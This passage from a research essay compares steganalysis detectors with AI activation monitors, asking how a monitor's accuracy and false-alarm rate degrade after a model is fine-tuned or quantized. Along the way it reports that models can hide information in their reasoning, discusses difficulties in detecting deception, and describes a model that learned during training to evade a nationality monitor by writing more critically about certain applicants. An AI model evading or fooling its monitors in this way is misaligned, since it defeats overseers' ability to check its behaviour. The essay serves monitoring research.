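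The developer cannot calculate λ without labels from the new source, because λ includes an error on that source. A small divergence does not guarantee a small λ either. For example, two equally common groups of activations, one harmless and one bad, could swap roles after an update. The unlabelled data would look the same as before, so the divergence would be zero, but a previously perfect monitor would be wrong every time. The theorem would still hold, because λ would be 1. Abecidan and colleagues mention the same danger in steganalysis: if half the images in each source are stegos, a method that matches the two unlabelled distributions may match covers to stegos.

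A better algorithm can't solve this problem without further assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove that an algorithm with labels from the old source but none from the new one isn't guaranteed to succeed unless the unlabelled distributions are similar and some classifier in H does well on both sources. Covariate shift, the assumption that the same input always has the same label, can't replace either condition. Steganalysts often make this assumption, and Abecidan and colleagues (2024) do so explicitly. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) contains a related result for algorithms that predict a number. These algorithms need some assumption about the labels of the new data even if they may reject new data that look too different from the training data.

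The bound has a further weakness when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and an update rotates the harmful examples by 60 degrees, as in the worked example, but leaves the harmless ones alone. The distributions of all requests before and after the update differ by at most 0.01%, so the divergence is almost zero. The overall error rate also barely changes, since missing every harmful request would cause errors on only 0.01% of traffic. But recall falls from 37% to 9.2%. To detect this loss, the developer needs to measure recall separately, on labelled harmful examples from the new model.

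*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about thresholds set separately for each class. If the shift can take any form, the thresholds can be certified with a labelled sample from the new source but not with unlabelled inputs, which show only how the features have moved. Even with labels, some of the lost performance may be unrecoverable. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), the correct labels changed while the inputs stayed the same, and the classifier could decline to answer. When the change was moderate, fresh labels restored the classifier's precision (the share of its answers that were right) to 0.913, but it then answered only about half as many inputs. When the change was twice as large, the recalibrated system declined to answer at all.

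### Sensitivity against robustness

A detector can avoid mismatch by using only features that stay the same from source to source, but the most informative features may be among those that change. Suppose that a message raises feature A by one standard deviation and feature B by two in every source, and that the noise in the two features is independent. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best linear detector that uses both features has a recall of 46%, while one that uses only A has 9.2%. Now suppose that a new source lowers B by two standard deviations for all images. At the old threshold, the first detector's recall drops to 3%, while the second's stays at 9.2%. A new threshold would fully restore the first detector's recall, but somebody would first have to notice the shift.

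Steganalysts face this trade-off when they choose between DCTR and cc-JRM, an older feature set for JPEG images. DCTR decompresses the image, applies 64 filters based on the patterns JPEG uses to encode a block, and counts how often each output value occurs. cc-JRM counts how often particular combinations of rounded JPEG coefficients occur in the image and in a reference copy that has been slightly cropped and recompressed. Each set is robust to a different change of source, and the one that is more robust to changes in JPEG quality is less accurate on matched images. This is probably because the quality setting and the hidden message both alter the statistics of the rounded coefficients, so features that respond less to one tend to respond less to the other.

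Mallet and colleagues note that combining several feature sets improves detection when the training and test sources match, but can make it worse when they don't.

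## Which remedies held up in steganalysis?

Because no feature set withstands every change of source, most remedies change the detector's training images instead of its features. The most reliable remedy is to train on the true source, which Mallet and colleagues call the clairvoyant scenario. The steganalyst needs only covers from that source, since anyone who knows the hiding algorithm can make stegos from them. Training on the true source removes the regret by definition and leaves only the intrinsic difficulty. In 2024, Abecidan and colleagues trained detectors on the three Flickr photographers' pictures, with hidden messages half as large as in their later experiments. The matched error was 8% for the Sony pictures, 21% for the Nikon and 19% for the Canon.

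The covers are hard to get, because the steganographer would have to publish the source, reveal it by accident or give it up under pressure. So in practice, the clairvoyant detector is mostly a benchmark for remedies that need less information.

### Training on many sources

A steganalyst who doesn't know the source can train one detector on images from many sources. This is called mixed training, or "holistic" steganalysis. The main alternative, "atomistic" steganalysis, is to train a separate detector for each source, plus a selector that identifies each incoming image's source and passes the image to the matching detector.

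In 2020, Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues compared source-matched detectors with mixed training, using the older, hand-designed features. Their selector identified an image's source with up to 97.6% accuracy, so most images reached the right detector. Mixed training did as well as the source-matched detectors only after its training set had grown from 5,000 samples to 110,000.

Neural networks need far less data for this. In the 2022 experiments with EfficientNet, Giboulot and colleagues also trained a detector on a mixed set that was no larger than the others and had equal numbers of images from each source. In the processing experiments, this meant roughly 1,000 training covers from each of seven pipelines. The mixed detector's regret never exceeded 6.0 points on any pipeline or camera. It averaged between 1 and 3 points on each camera, compared with 5 to 28 for detectors trained on a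 single wrong pipeline. On the Canon's bilinear images, the mixed detector did exactly as well as one trained only on such images. Mixing also worked for changes of camera, with regrets of at most 3.6 points, and for changes of ISO, with regrets of at most 5.0.

These are the best results for any remedy, but every pipeline in the test was also in the training data. The experiment shows that one network can learn seven sources at once from a modest number of images, but not that it would do well on an eighth. Giboulot and colleagues warn that the diversity of processing in real-world images may be hard to handle.

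Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022), in *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*, tested mixed training on sources outside the mix and asked which sources a mix should contain. They took 1,115 raw photographs from one Canon model and developed them through 243 pipelines, made by combining three settings for each of five operations. They trained a linear detector on each pipeline and, for each detector, listed the pipelines on which its regret stayed within a chosen tolerance. Then they picked the pipeline with the longest list, crossed the pipelines on it off the other lists, and repeated this until no pipeline remained.

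With a tolerance of 10 points, five pipelines were enough to cover all 243, and two of the five covered 94% of them. A tolerance of 2 points required 26 pipelines. Abecidan and colleagues dropped any selected pipeline that covered fewer than ten sources, because these unusual and difficult sources made training worse. They then fine-tuned a neural network on a mix of the remaining pipelines and tested it on three outside collections. ALASKA contains pictures from 479 cameras, BOSS and BOWS-2 are older research databases, and the Flickr pictures came from Canon cameras, with unknown processing. The table gives the regret in percentage points.

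| Pipelines in the mix | Training covers | ALASKA | BOSS and BOWS-2 | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 243 | 64,000 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Selected, tolerance 2 points | 18,000 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Selected, tolerance 4 points | 18,000 | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| Selected, tolerance 6 points | 14,000 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Selected, tolerance 8 points | 11,000 | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Selected, tolerance 10 points | 7,000 | 5 | 10 | 13 |

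The best selection nearly halved the regret on Flickr using about a sixth of the images. Chance doesn't easily explain this, since mixes of the same number of randomly chosen pipelines averaged 17 points of regret there. Training on ALASKA, with all its cameras, gave a regret of 19 points on Flickr. Abecidan and colleagues conclude that variety in the noise matters more than variety in the content, and that choosing pipelines carefully is better than collecting as many as possible.

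The table also shows why that advice is hard to act on. The regret on Flickr doesn't fall steadily as the tolerance changes, and two of the five selections did no better than using everything. A steganalyst without labelled Flickr images could not have known that a tolerance of 8 points was the right choice. The same selection was the worst in the table on BOSS and BOWS-2, where randomly chosen pipelines had a regret of only 7 points. Abecidan and colleagues attribute this partly to their noisy, high-ISO training photographs, since BOSS and BOWS-2 contain mostly low-ISO ones. Even the best mix had an error of about 34% on Flickr, because the matched error there was already 24%.

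Running several detectors together is a related way to cover more sources. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) notes that these ensembles use more resources, still need representative training data and can fail on unfamiliar covers or hiding methods.

### Choosing a detector for each source

A source-matched detector does as well as a clairvoyant one when the pool includes the right source and the selector picks it. Mallet and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible sources for a complete pool, so some images will match none of the selector's options. The selector's mistakes also add to those of the detectors.

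A small pool can still work well for sources outside it if they resemble those in it. In their 2023 experiment with 1,000 pipelines, Abecidan and colleagues used the set-covering method to find eight pipelines, at least one of which kept the regret below 5 points for each target. They then trained a selector to assign each image to one of the eight. The median regret was 1.4 points, but 8.7% of the targets had a regret above 5 points, and the worst had 25. Since a perfect selector would have kept every target below 5, the larger regrets came from choosing the wrong detector.

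Choosing by chordal distance did better, with no more than 2% of targets having a regret above 5 points. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because it could choose from hundreds of pipelines and the selector had only eight. The method also needs a batch of images that all came through the same pipeline. With 100 images instead of 500, between 2.5% and 4.6% of targets had a regret above 5 points, depending on how many images contained messages. With ten images, the figure was between 24% and 45%, because ten are too few to estimate the directions in which a source varies.

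Abecidan and colleagues then used the chordal distance to build a training source instead of choosing one. They developed raw photographs with some initial settings, measured the distance to the target batch, changed the settings and repeated the process. In a test on 30,000 pairs of sources with regrets above 20 points, the regret fell to 5 points or less in 88% of cases after at most 100 rounds. But these targets all came from the same three operations in the same software, so the search could always have found the right settings, which isn't guaranteed when a stranger has edited the images.

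### Adapting to unlabelled images

Domain adaptation uses unlabelled images from a new source to bring it and the labelled source closer together. The simplest version centres the features by subtracting the batch average from each image's features. This corrects a shift but not a rotation. It can also hide a guilty sender, because after centring, a batch containing only stego images has the same average as a batch of covers.

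Ker and Pevný tested centring as a remedy, using Flickr images, in *A Mishmash of Methods for Mitigating the Model Mismatch Mess* (2014). They kept the hiding method and the detector fixed and tried to separate the effects of mismatch in feature space. Centring and combining several classifiers considerably reduced the loss from mismatch but did not eliminate it. They describe the work as a pilot study.

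More elaborate methods match other statistics or learn a new feature space where the sources overlap. Mallet and colleagues warn that matching a few statistics may not be enough.

In 2024, Abecidan and colleagues proposed adapting the training images instead. Their method, TADA (Target Alignment through Data Adaptation), tries to imitate the unknown processing and then trains a new detector on the result:

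1. Take 500 raw photographs and pass them through a small adjustable filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. The weights must add up to 1.
2. Compress the results with the quantization table of the images under investigation.
3. Remove the picture content from both sets with a high-pass filter, leaving mostly noise.
4. Compare the two sets of noise, using their covariances (how strongly neighbouring pixels vary, and vary together) and a measure of distance between their distributions.
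5. Adjust the filter to reduce the differences, and repeat.
6. Develop 1,000 fresh raw photographs with the finished filter, hide messages in copies of them and train a detector on the pairs.

For TADA to work, an image's processing must affect its noise more than a hidden message does. Modern hiding algorithms make this more likely because they are designed to preserve the cover's statistics. TADA can therefore learn from a batch even when the number of stegos in it is unknown.

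Abecidan and colleagues compared TADA with other remedies on images from the three Flickr photographers. The table shows the error rates when the unlabelled batch contained 500 covers. The mix, the selector and the chordal distance all used the eight pipelines from the 2023 work.

| Method | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the photographer's own pictures | 8% | 21% | 19% |
| No remedy except the right quantization table | 46% | 36% | 50% |
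| Mixed training | 39% | 30% | 48% |
| Selector and source-matched detectors | 44% | 25% | 50% |
| Source with the smallest chordal distance | 43% | 25% | 49% |
| Subspace alignment | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| Covariance alignment | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| TADA | 26% | 38% | 44% |

TADA removed more than half of the regret on the Sony pictures, far more than any other remedy. On the Nikon pictures it did slightly worse than no remedy, and the source-matched detectors did best. No remedy worked well on the Canon pictures. Abecidan and colleagues suspect that the Canon photographer processed different pictures in different ways, which TADA can't handle because it fits a single filter to the whole batch. They suggest sorting such a batch into groups with similar noise and fitting a filter to each group.

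Subspace alignment and covariance alignment are standard domain adaptation methods that transform the features so that the two sources vary in similar ways. Covariance alignment reduced every detector to chance accuracy. Subspace alignment helped on the Sony pictures but made a partly useful Nikon detector nearly useless, even though Abecidan and colleagues had used the test labels to find the method's best setting. A steganalyst who picked a remedy without labels could therefore easily have made detection worse.

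The results for the mix and the selector also show that their earlier success on pipelines devised by researchers did not carry over to the pipelines that people use. The eight pipelines represented the 1,000 artificial ones to within 5 points, but the mixed detector had a regret of 31 points on the Sony pictures and 29 on the Canon pictures.

Other filters and loss functions reduced TADA's error to 23% on the Sony pictures and 31% on the Canon ones. Again, choosing those versions would have required labels. TADA is also limited by its use of a single filter, which can't reproduce resizing or strongly nonlinear editing.

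In 2026, Abecidan and colleagues revised the method by adding a penalty for unrealistic images, because matching the noise alone could push the filter towards pictures that saturate after compression. They also estimated the covariances from parts of the image where the steganographer was unlikely to have hidden anything. They report substantial gains over both mixed training and source-matched detectors. The revised method still assumes that the whole batch went through one pipeline and that the steganalyst knows the hiding algorithm and the size of the messages.

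### Refusing to decide

If no remedy is reliable on every source, it would still help to know when the detector has failed. Ker and Pevný considered detectors that can output "don't know" as well as "cover" or "stego". *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, 2019) presents a way to recognise such cases without labels, by hiding a second message in every image.

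They train two classifiers. Classifier A distinguishes covers from stegos, and classifier B distinguishes stegos from "double stegos", which contain two messages. To test a new image, they hide a random message in a copy of it and run both classifiers on the original and the copy. If A calls the original a cover, B should call the copy a stego. If A calls the original a stego, B should call the copy a double stego. B should never call the original a double stego, and A should never call the copy a cover. An image that breaks any of these rules is inconsistent.

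The number of inconsistencies gives an estimate of the error rate. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías assume that a detector guesses on the images it can't handle, and so gets half of them right. If those are also the images that produce inconsistencies, then

predicted error = number of inconsistent images ÷ (2 × number of images).

Detectors trained on images from BOSS were tested on 5,000 cover images and 5,000 stego images from each of three databases. The last column of the table shows the error on the images that passed the check.

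| Test images | True error | Predicted error | Inconsistent images | Error on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 25.2% | 25.2% | 50% | 14.8% |
| BOWS-2 | 43.3% | 44.3% | 89% | 64.3% |
| ALASKA | 48.3% | 47.6% | 95% | 43.9% |

The predicted error was within about a percentage point of the true error each time, and it was usually close for a neural network too. When the sources matched, refusing to classify the inconsistent images cut the error from 25.2% to 14.8% but left half of the images undecided. On BOWS-2, the detector was wrong about nearly two thirds of the images that passed, which is worse than guessing. An image that both classifiers misjudge in the same way still looks consistent. The check is therefore better suited to rejecting a detector for a whole batch than to identifying which individual decisions a steganalyst can trust.

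The batch-level check is useful for estimating how well a detector separates covers from stegos, but its prediction can be far from the error rate on an unbalanced batch. In one test, every BOWS-2 image contained a message, and the detector's error was only 3.7% because it labelled almost every image a stego. The check predicted 47.6%, which is close to the detector's error on a balanced batch. When every image was a cover, the true error was 82.8% and the check predicted 41.0%.

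These results are consistent with the theorems on unlabelled data because the steganalyst also knows the hiding algorithm, and so can add a message to any image from the new source and see whether the classifiers respond as they should. The check becomes unreliable when that knowledge is wrong. In one test, the real messages filled 0.4 bits per pixel, but the steganalyst had assumed 0.2. The true error was 28.5%, and the check predicted 42.0%. When the steganalyst assumed 0.6 instead, the true error was 28.2% and the prediction was 18.0%, so a stego-scheme mismatch can make a detector look considerably better than it is.

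### How the remedies rank

Mallet and colleagues compared the remedies by collecting results from eight studies and calculating the relative regret for each. Mixed training did best, followed by source-matched detectors and domain adaptation. Most results for source-matched detectors had a relative regret of up to 1, meaning the error was at most twice the matched error. Less common techniques, such as treating stegos as outliers, did worse and varied the most.

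The ranking probably overstates the benefit of mixed training, because in one of the eight studies, the 2022 paper by Giboulot and colleagues, the training mix contained every source in the test. It also has the same weaknesses as the review's ranking of causes, since both rely on relative regret. Elsewhere, the review finds that source-matched detectors do better on a fixed set of known sources, while mixed training does better when images can come from anywhere. The Flickr results fit this pattern only loosely, since the best remedy varied by photographer.

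Mixed training and domain adaptation sometimes beat the matched baseline. This is possible because the baseline is the error that a particular detector reached with a limited number of training images, which may not be the lowest error possible for that source. A noisy or heavily textured source can be hard to learn from, and a detector may learn more from images from other sources. In the 2022 ISO experiments, for example, the mixed detector beat the matched one by 0.9 points on images taken at ISO 1000, although a difference that small could also be chance.

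A steganographer can choose covers to make the mismatch as large as possible, which none of these tests account for. Mallet and colleagues compare this to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the steganalyst wins if the two players' choices match and the steganographer wins otherwise. Researchers have so far tested this game only in very constrained settings.

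## What does steganalysis predict for AI monitors?

If AI monitoring resembles steganalysis in the relevant ways, results from steganalysis suggest how well a monitor will work after the monitored model changes. The table shows which parts of the two problems correspond.

| Steganalysis | AI monitoring |
|---|---|
| Camera, settings and processing | Weights (including any fine-tuning), prompt format and sampling settings |
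| What the picture shows | The task or topic |
| Hidden message | The misbehaviour itself |
| Hiding method and message length | The kind of misbehaviour and how much of it there is |
| Cover-source mismatch | The monitor's training examples came from another checkpoint, prompt format or sampling setting |
| Stego-scheme mismatch | The monitor's training examples don't include this kind of misbehaviour |

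Some of these pairs match less closely than others. A photographer chooses the scene and the camera separately, but a prompt supplies both the topic and the format. Topic and misbehaviour also overlap, since a model can sabotage code only when it is writing code.

The comparison is an inference from how the two tasks work, not an established result. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) notes only in general terms that mismatch affects machine learning well beyond steganalysis. The closest published argument is in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), where Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues study language models that hide information in their own written reasoning. The classical way to detect this is to compare the reasoning with a known sample of innocent text. They object that collecting such a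 sample is circular, because one must already know which reasoning is innocent. They add that normal reasoning varies so much between models that a sample from one may not suit another, which is essentially cover-source mismatch.

An alternative is to measure how useful the text is to different readers. If a model's reasoning contains coded hints for passing difficult software tests, a reader who can decode them will pass more tests than an equally capable reader who can't. This method needs no sample of innocent text, but it needs a task on which the hidden content helps and a second reader of comparable ability. A more capable new model might therefore require a new second reader.

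### Six predictions

These predictions apply to a monitor left unchanged after the model is updated. A researcher could test most of them by training a monitor on each of several checkpoints, testing every monitor on every checkpoint and calculating the regrets.

1. The losses will be uneven and asymmetric. Some updates will barely affect a monitor and others will ruin it. A monitor trained on checkpoint A may fail on B even though one trained on B works well on A. It may also be hard to guess which checkpoint is better to train on. When Giboulot and colleagues compared five cameras, the two worst training sets came from the camera with the lowest matched error and the one with the highest.

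2. Changes in how the model produces its outputs will hurt more than changes of topic. A fair test would compare a new checkpoint on the old topics with the old checkpoint on new topics. The evidence from images is only moderate, because much of the average difference between processing and content came from one large result.

3. Updates of a similar kind will hurt less than updates of a different kind. A monitor trained on a model fine-tuned for customer service, for example, should do better on another customer-service version than on one fine-tuned for coding. The researcher has to define "similar" before seeing the losses, perhaps by measuring the distance between the two models' activations, although such a distance can't predict the asymmetry.

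4. High accuracy on one source will be a poor guide to accuracy on the next. Across many monitors, AUROC before an update should correlate only weakly with the loss after it. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) contains a recent example from steganalysis, which concerns methods that hide whole pictures inside other pictures. On unfamiliar datasets, leading detectors did no better than guessing.

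5. The false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can go badly wrong while AUROC looks healthy. This follows from the arithmetic of shifted scores, but direct evidence from steganalysis is thin because researchers often choose the best threshold afresh for each test set, which hides the problem. The libjpeg experiments are an exception. Raising the threshold to stop the false alarms has its own cost. Mallet and colleagues explain that a steganographer gains from mismatch partly because the steganalyst raises the threshold and then misses more messages.

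6. Mixed training will protect a monitor on the sources in the mix, with less assurance beyond them. In the image experiments, mixed training worked well on pipelines in the mix but left large regrets on two of the three Flickr photographers' pictures. To test this on AI models, a researcher should leave whole families of updates out of the mix, not just individual checkpoints.

### Deception may be a stronger signal

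Steganalysts look for an extremely weak signal, but much misbehaviour can be recognised from meaning. A request for help building a bomb means the same thing whichever model receives it, so a monitor that responds to this meaning should lose less accuracy than an image detector does.

A stronger signal leaves a monitor with higher recall after a rotation. In the earlier worked example, misbehaviour raised the monitor's score by 2 standard deviations, and a 60-degree rotation cut recall from 37% to 9.2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If misbehaviour raised the score by 6 standard deviations instead, the same rotation would cut recall from almost 100% to 75%. Recall would fall to 10% only after a rotation of about 80 degrees.

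A strong signal doesn't by itself protect the false-alarm rate. If an update raises every harmless score by one standard deviation, false alarms go from 1% to 9.2%, however obvious the misbehaviour is. But the wider gap lets the developer set a higher threshold. At a threshold of 4, the monitor would still catch 98% of misbehaviour, and the same rise in scores would raise false alarms to only about 0.1%.

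If deception is a strong signal, severe losses (prediction 1) should be rarer, and good performance before an update should be a better guide to performance after it (prediction 4). The prediction about false alarms (5) still holds unless the developer has raised the threshold in advance. The prediction that topic matters less than the model (2) could even be wrong, because topic affects meaning directly. For example, a probe trained on lies about geography might partly have learned to recognise geography.

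Nobody knows yet how strong and consistent the signal of deception is. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, argue that a detector can generalise only if something consistent happens whenever a model deceives. Current models often do show a consistent sign, because they struggle to carry out complex deception without spelling it out in their written reasoning. But Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. They also suggest that deception could be a pattern in a language model's behaviour with no common internal signal for a probe to read. Similarly, a chess program may often play a particular kind of attack without containing anything that represents it, because each instance comes separately out of the program's search for good moves.

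Narrow targets may also resemble hidden messages more than they resemble broad meanings. Duan found that monitors for personal information were much more fragile than monitors for harmful requests. Duan suggests that these specific details occupy directions in which the activations vary little, so fine-tuning displaces them more easily.

AUROC on the old checkpoint measures the signal against the variation within one source, so a high value doesn't show that the monitor will still work after an update. For that, the signal also has to be large compared with the difference between sources. Detectors trained on the same photographer's work easily found the large messages in the Flickr pictures, but Abecidan and colleagues still measured large regrets for detectors trained on other sources.

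### The developer knows the source

A steganalyst receives pictures from a stranger and has to work out how the stranger made them. Ker and Pevný consider mismatch highly realistic because a steganalyst rarely has much training data from the opponent, if any. The developer of an AI model, by contrast, knows which checkpoint is running and can generate as much ordinary output from it as the monitor's training requires.

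This makes source-matched monitors more attractive. The developer can keep one for each checkpoint and doesn't need a selector, whose mistakes caused the larger regrets in the image experiments. The limits of mixed training (prediction 6) matter less, because the developer seldom has to prepare for an unknown checkpoint. Withholding a decision also becomes easier. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* suggests that the ultimate solution may be to detect the mismatch and then raise an alarm or withhold the decision. A developer can skip the detection step by treating every update as a mismatch until somebody has rechecked the monitor.

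The developer can also run the same prompts through the old and new checkpoints and compare the activations pair by pair. The equivalent for a steganalyst would be to photograph a stranger's scenes again with another camera, which isn't possible. Pairs can reveal changes that are invisible in separate batches of unlabelled data. For example, if a harmless and a harmful group of activations swap places, the pairs show that each prompt's activations have moved to the other group's old position.

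The comparison is only useful if each prompt keeps the same label after the model is updated. That is a safe assumption for a monitor that detects harmful requests, because a harmful request is still harmful. But if the monitor detects the model's lies, the label may change, because the new model may answer honestly where the old one lied.

Knowing the source makes a monitor easier to repair but doesn't reduce an unrepaired monitor's losses, so the first five predictions stand. Like the steganalyst, some people who run monitors don't know the source. For example, a company that rents a model over the internet may not know when the provider has changed it.

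### Developers can't produce real deception on demand

Retraining on the true source and the consistency check by Lerch-Hostalot and Megías both require the steganalyst to be able to add a message to any image.

No algorithm adds real deception to an honest conversation, so labelled examples of deception are hard to get. They are much easier to get for harmful requests, because the developer can give the new checkpoint the same labelled prompts as the old one. But to label a model's own behaviour as deceptive, somebody has to judge what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have the confidently labelled examples needed to evaluate a detector for it.

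Researchers often get a model to lie by giving it a role. In one test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro hid a breach, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. Smith and colleagues doubt that this is deception, since a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't trying to fool the reader. Training a model to lie in response to a cue has a different weakness, because the model may lie automatically, without planning to deceive. Researchers could instead label responses using the model's written reasoning, but they would then mislabel as honest any deception that the model doesn't write down.

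A test designed to make a model deceive may also stop working when the model changes. Smith and colleagues discuss an early version of a test in which the user asks a question about viruses and says that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon. The test counts a wrong answer as deceptive if the model normally gets the question right. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, frequently gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which is hardly deceptive. Smith and colleagues warn that an evaluation designed for one model may need adapting for another. If a monitor's recall falls after an update, the monitor may have become worse, or the test may no longer produce deception.

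For deception monitors, this weakens every remedy that needs labelled misbehaviour from the new checkpoint, including retraining and source-matched monitors, and it rules out the consistency check. It also makes the predictions harder to test, because matched error, and therefore regret, can't be calculated without trustworthy examples of deception. The false-alarm part of prediction 5 is the easiest to test because it needs only harmless examples.

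### An update can change the misbehaviour too

Changing the camera doesn't change the steganographer's algorithm, so researchers can keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the cover images. They can't separate the effects of fine-tuning a model in this way, because the same weights produce both its ordinary behaviour and its misbehaviour.

In the earlier notation, an update moves the harmless examples by Δ and may also change the displacement that misbehaviour causes from δ to δ′. The gap between the monitor's scores for harmless and bad examples then changes from *w* · δ to *w* · δ′. The developer can measure *w* · Δ by testing harmless examples, but learns nothing about δ′ from them. The displacement may have changed because the model now represents the same lie differently, which is a source mismatch, or because it now tells another kind of lie, which corresponds to a stego-scheme mismatch.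 Recall may fall by the same amount in both cases.

Smith and colleagues describe a model whose misbehaviour changed during training in response to a monitor. The model summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while the monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch.

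The prediction that similar updates do less damage (3) is therefore less certain for AI monitors, because even a small update of a familiar kind may change the misbehaviour considerably if it trains the model on that behaviour. The prediction that past accuracy is a poor guide (4) is more likely to hold. Remedies that use only examples of ordinary behaviour, such as moving the threshold or aligning the new activations with the old ones, may leave the monitor unable to detect the new misbehaviour.

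But retraining a behaviour doesn't always harm its monitor. Duan found that the refusal monitor stayed comparatively stable after an update aimed at refusals, though Duan suspects that the monitors for personal information degraded partly because updates had retrained how that information was handled.

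## What happens to activation monitors when a model is fine-tuned or compressed?

Duan ran the broadest test so far of how updates affect monitors. It resembles the steganalysts' experiments with cameras and pipelines, in which they trained a detector on one source, froze it and tried it on others. Duan trained four linear probes on each of two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. The refusal-compliance probe separates dangerous requests from safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. It doesn't check whether the model refuses. All four probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

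Duan then updated the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits. Three of these were used only for Qwen. Another three updates used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. One adapter was trained for general instruction following, one for safe behaviour and one for removing personal data. Three more updates merged these adapters into the model's weights. The last used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits. With six layers and five random subsets of the training data, this gave 2,520 combinations, or cells.

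| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

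Quantization did little harm to the probes at any layer, while fine-tuning often made them stale. Duan suggests this is because quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour and fine-tuning isn't.

There is less independent evidence than the number of cells suggests. A merged adapter has almost the same effect as an unmerged one, so the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only four adapters per model. The percentages also count all six layers equally, although a developer would normally pick a layer that works well. The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA isn't quite fair, because the only QLoRA adapter was a safety adapter. Safety training caused most of the harmfulness monitor's losses, and privacy training barely affected it, so the kind of adapter may explain part of the gap.

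### Small losses in AUROC, larger losses in recall

The four monitors differed as much as the updates did. These figures cover all twelve updates, including quantization.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% |
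| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% |

Only 16 of the 768 large drops came from quantization, so among fine-tuned models the personal-data monitor had a large drop in more than 80% of cells. Monitors that were more accurate beforehand lost less. This counts against prediction 4 (that past accuracy is a poor guide), but four monitors is a very small sample.

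For harmful requests, the median loss in AUROC was 0.024, while recall at 1% false alarms fell by 10 percentage points. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, whereas this recall figure is the share of harmful prompts that score higher than 99% of the harmless ones. The two losses are consistent with each other, because if both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a fall in AUROC from 0.946 to 0.922 lowers recall from 48% to 37%.

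Each recall figure is noisy because the test sets had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm. The medians should be steadier. A new threshold can't repair the loss they show, because recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is already calculated with a threshold that gives that rate on the updated model.

### Drift or erasure

Duan's results show that the signal survived fine-tuning. Probes retrained on the updated activations in 42 cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so nearly all of the loss was what steganalysts call regret. Mapping the new activations back to the old coordinates also repaired the stale probes. Neither method could have worked if fine-tuning had erased the signal.

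Forty-two cells are few compared with 768 large drops, and a median can hide cells where retraining failed. But other work supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained new probes for truthfulness on successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model with public intermediate checkpoints. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. The probes made fewer errors on the versions after post-training than on the base model, whatever the number of labelled examples.

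Duan's study doesn't explain which directions in the activations move, or why adapting a quantized model did more harm than either step alone. Its relevance to misbehaviour is also limited, because the models were small, the fine-tuning used only adapters, and it tested no monitors for deception or sabotage.

### Training the whole model

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that turning a base model into a chat or reasoning model did very little harm to probes, although this usually takes far more training than fitting an adapter. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then ran them unchanged on two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, training the base model on 800,000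 examples curated with its larger R1 model. The probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on one set of prompts, and between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second.

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had nevertheless rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In the earlier worked example, a 35-degree rotation would lower AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.88, but recall at 1% false alarms would fall from 37% to 25%. The real probes lost less AUROC than that, partly because the successors separated the two kinds of prompt better than the base models did. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the old probe's AUROC rose from 0.899 to 0.926, but a new probe reached 0.951. The gap between the two probes, 0.025, is the old probe's regret. Across the eight successors, regret ranged from 0.006 to 0.033.

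### Freezing the threshold too

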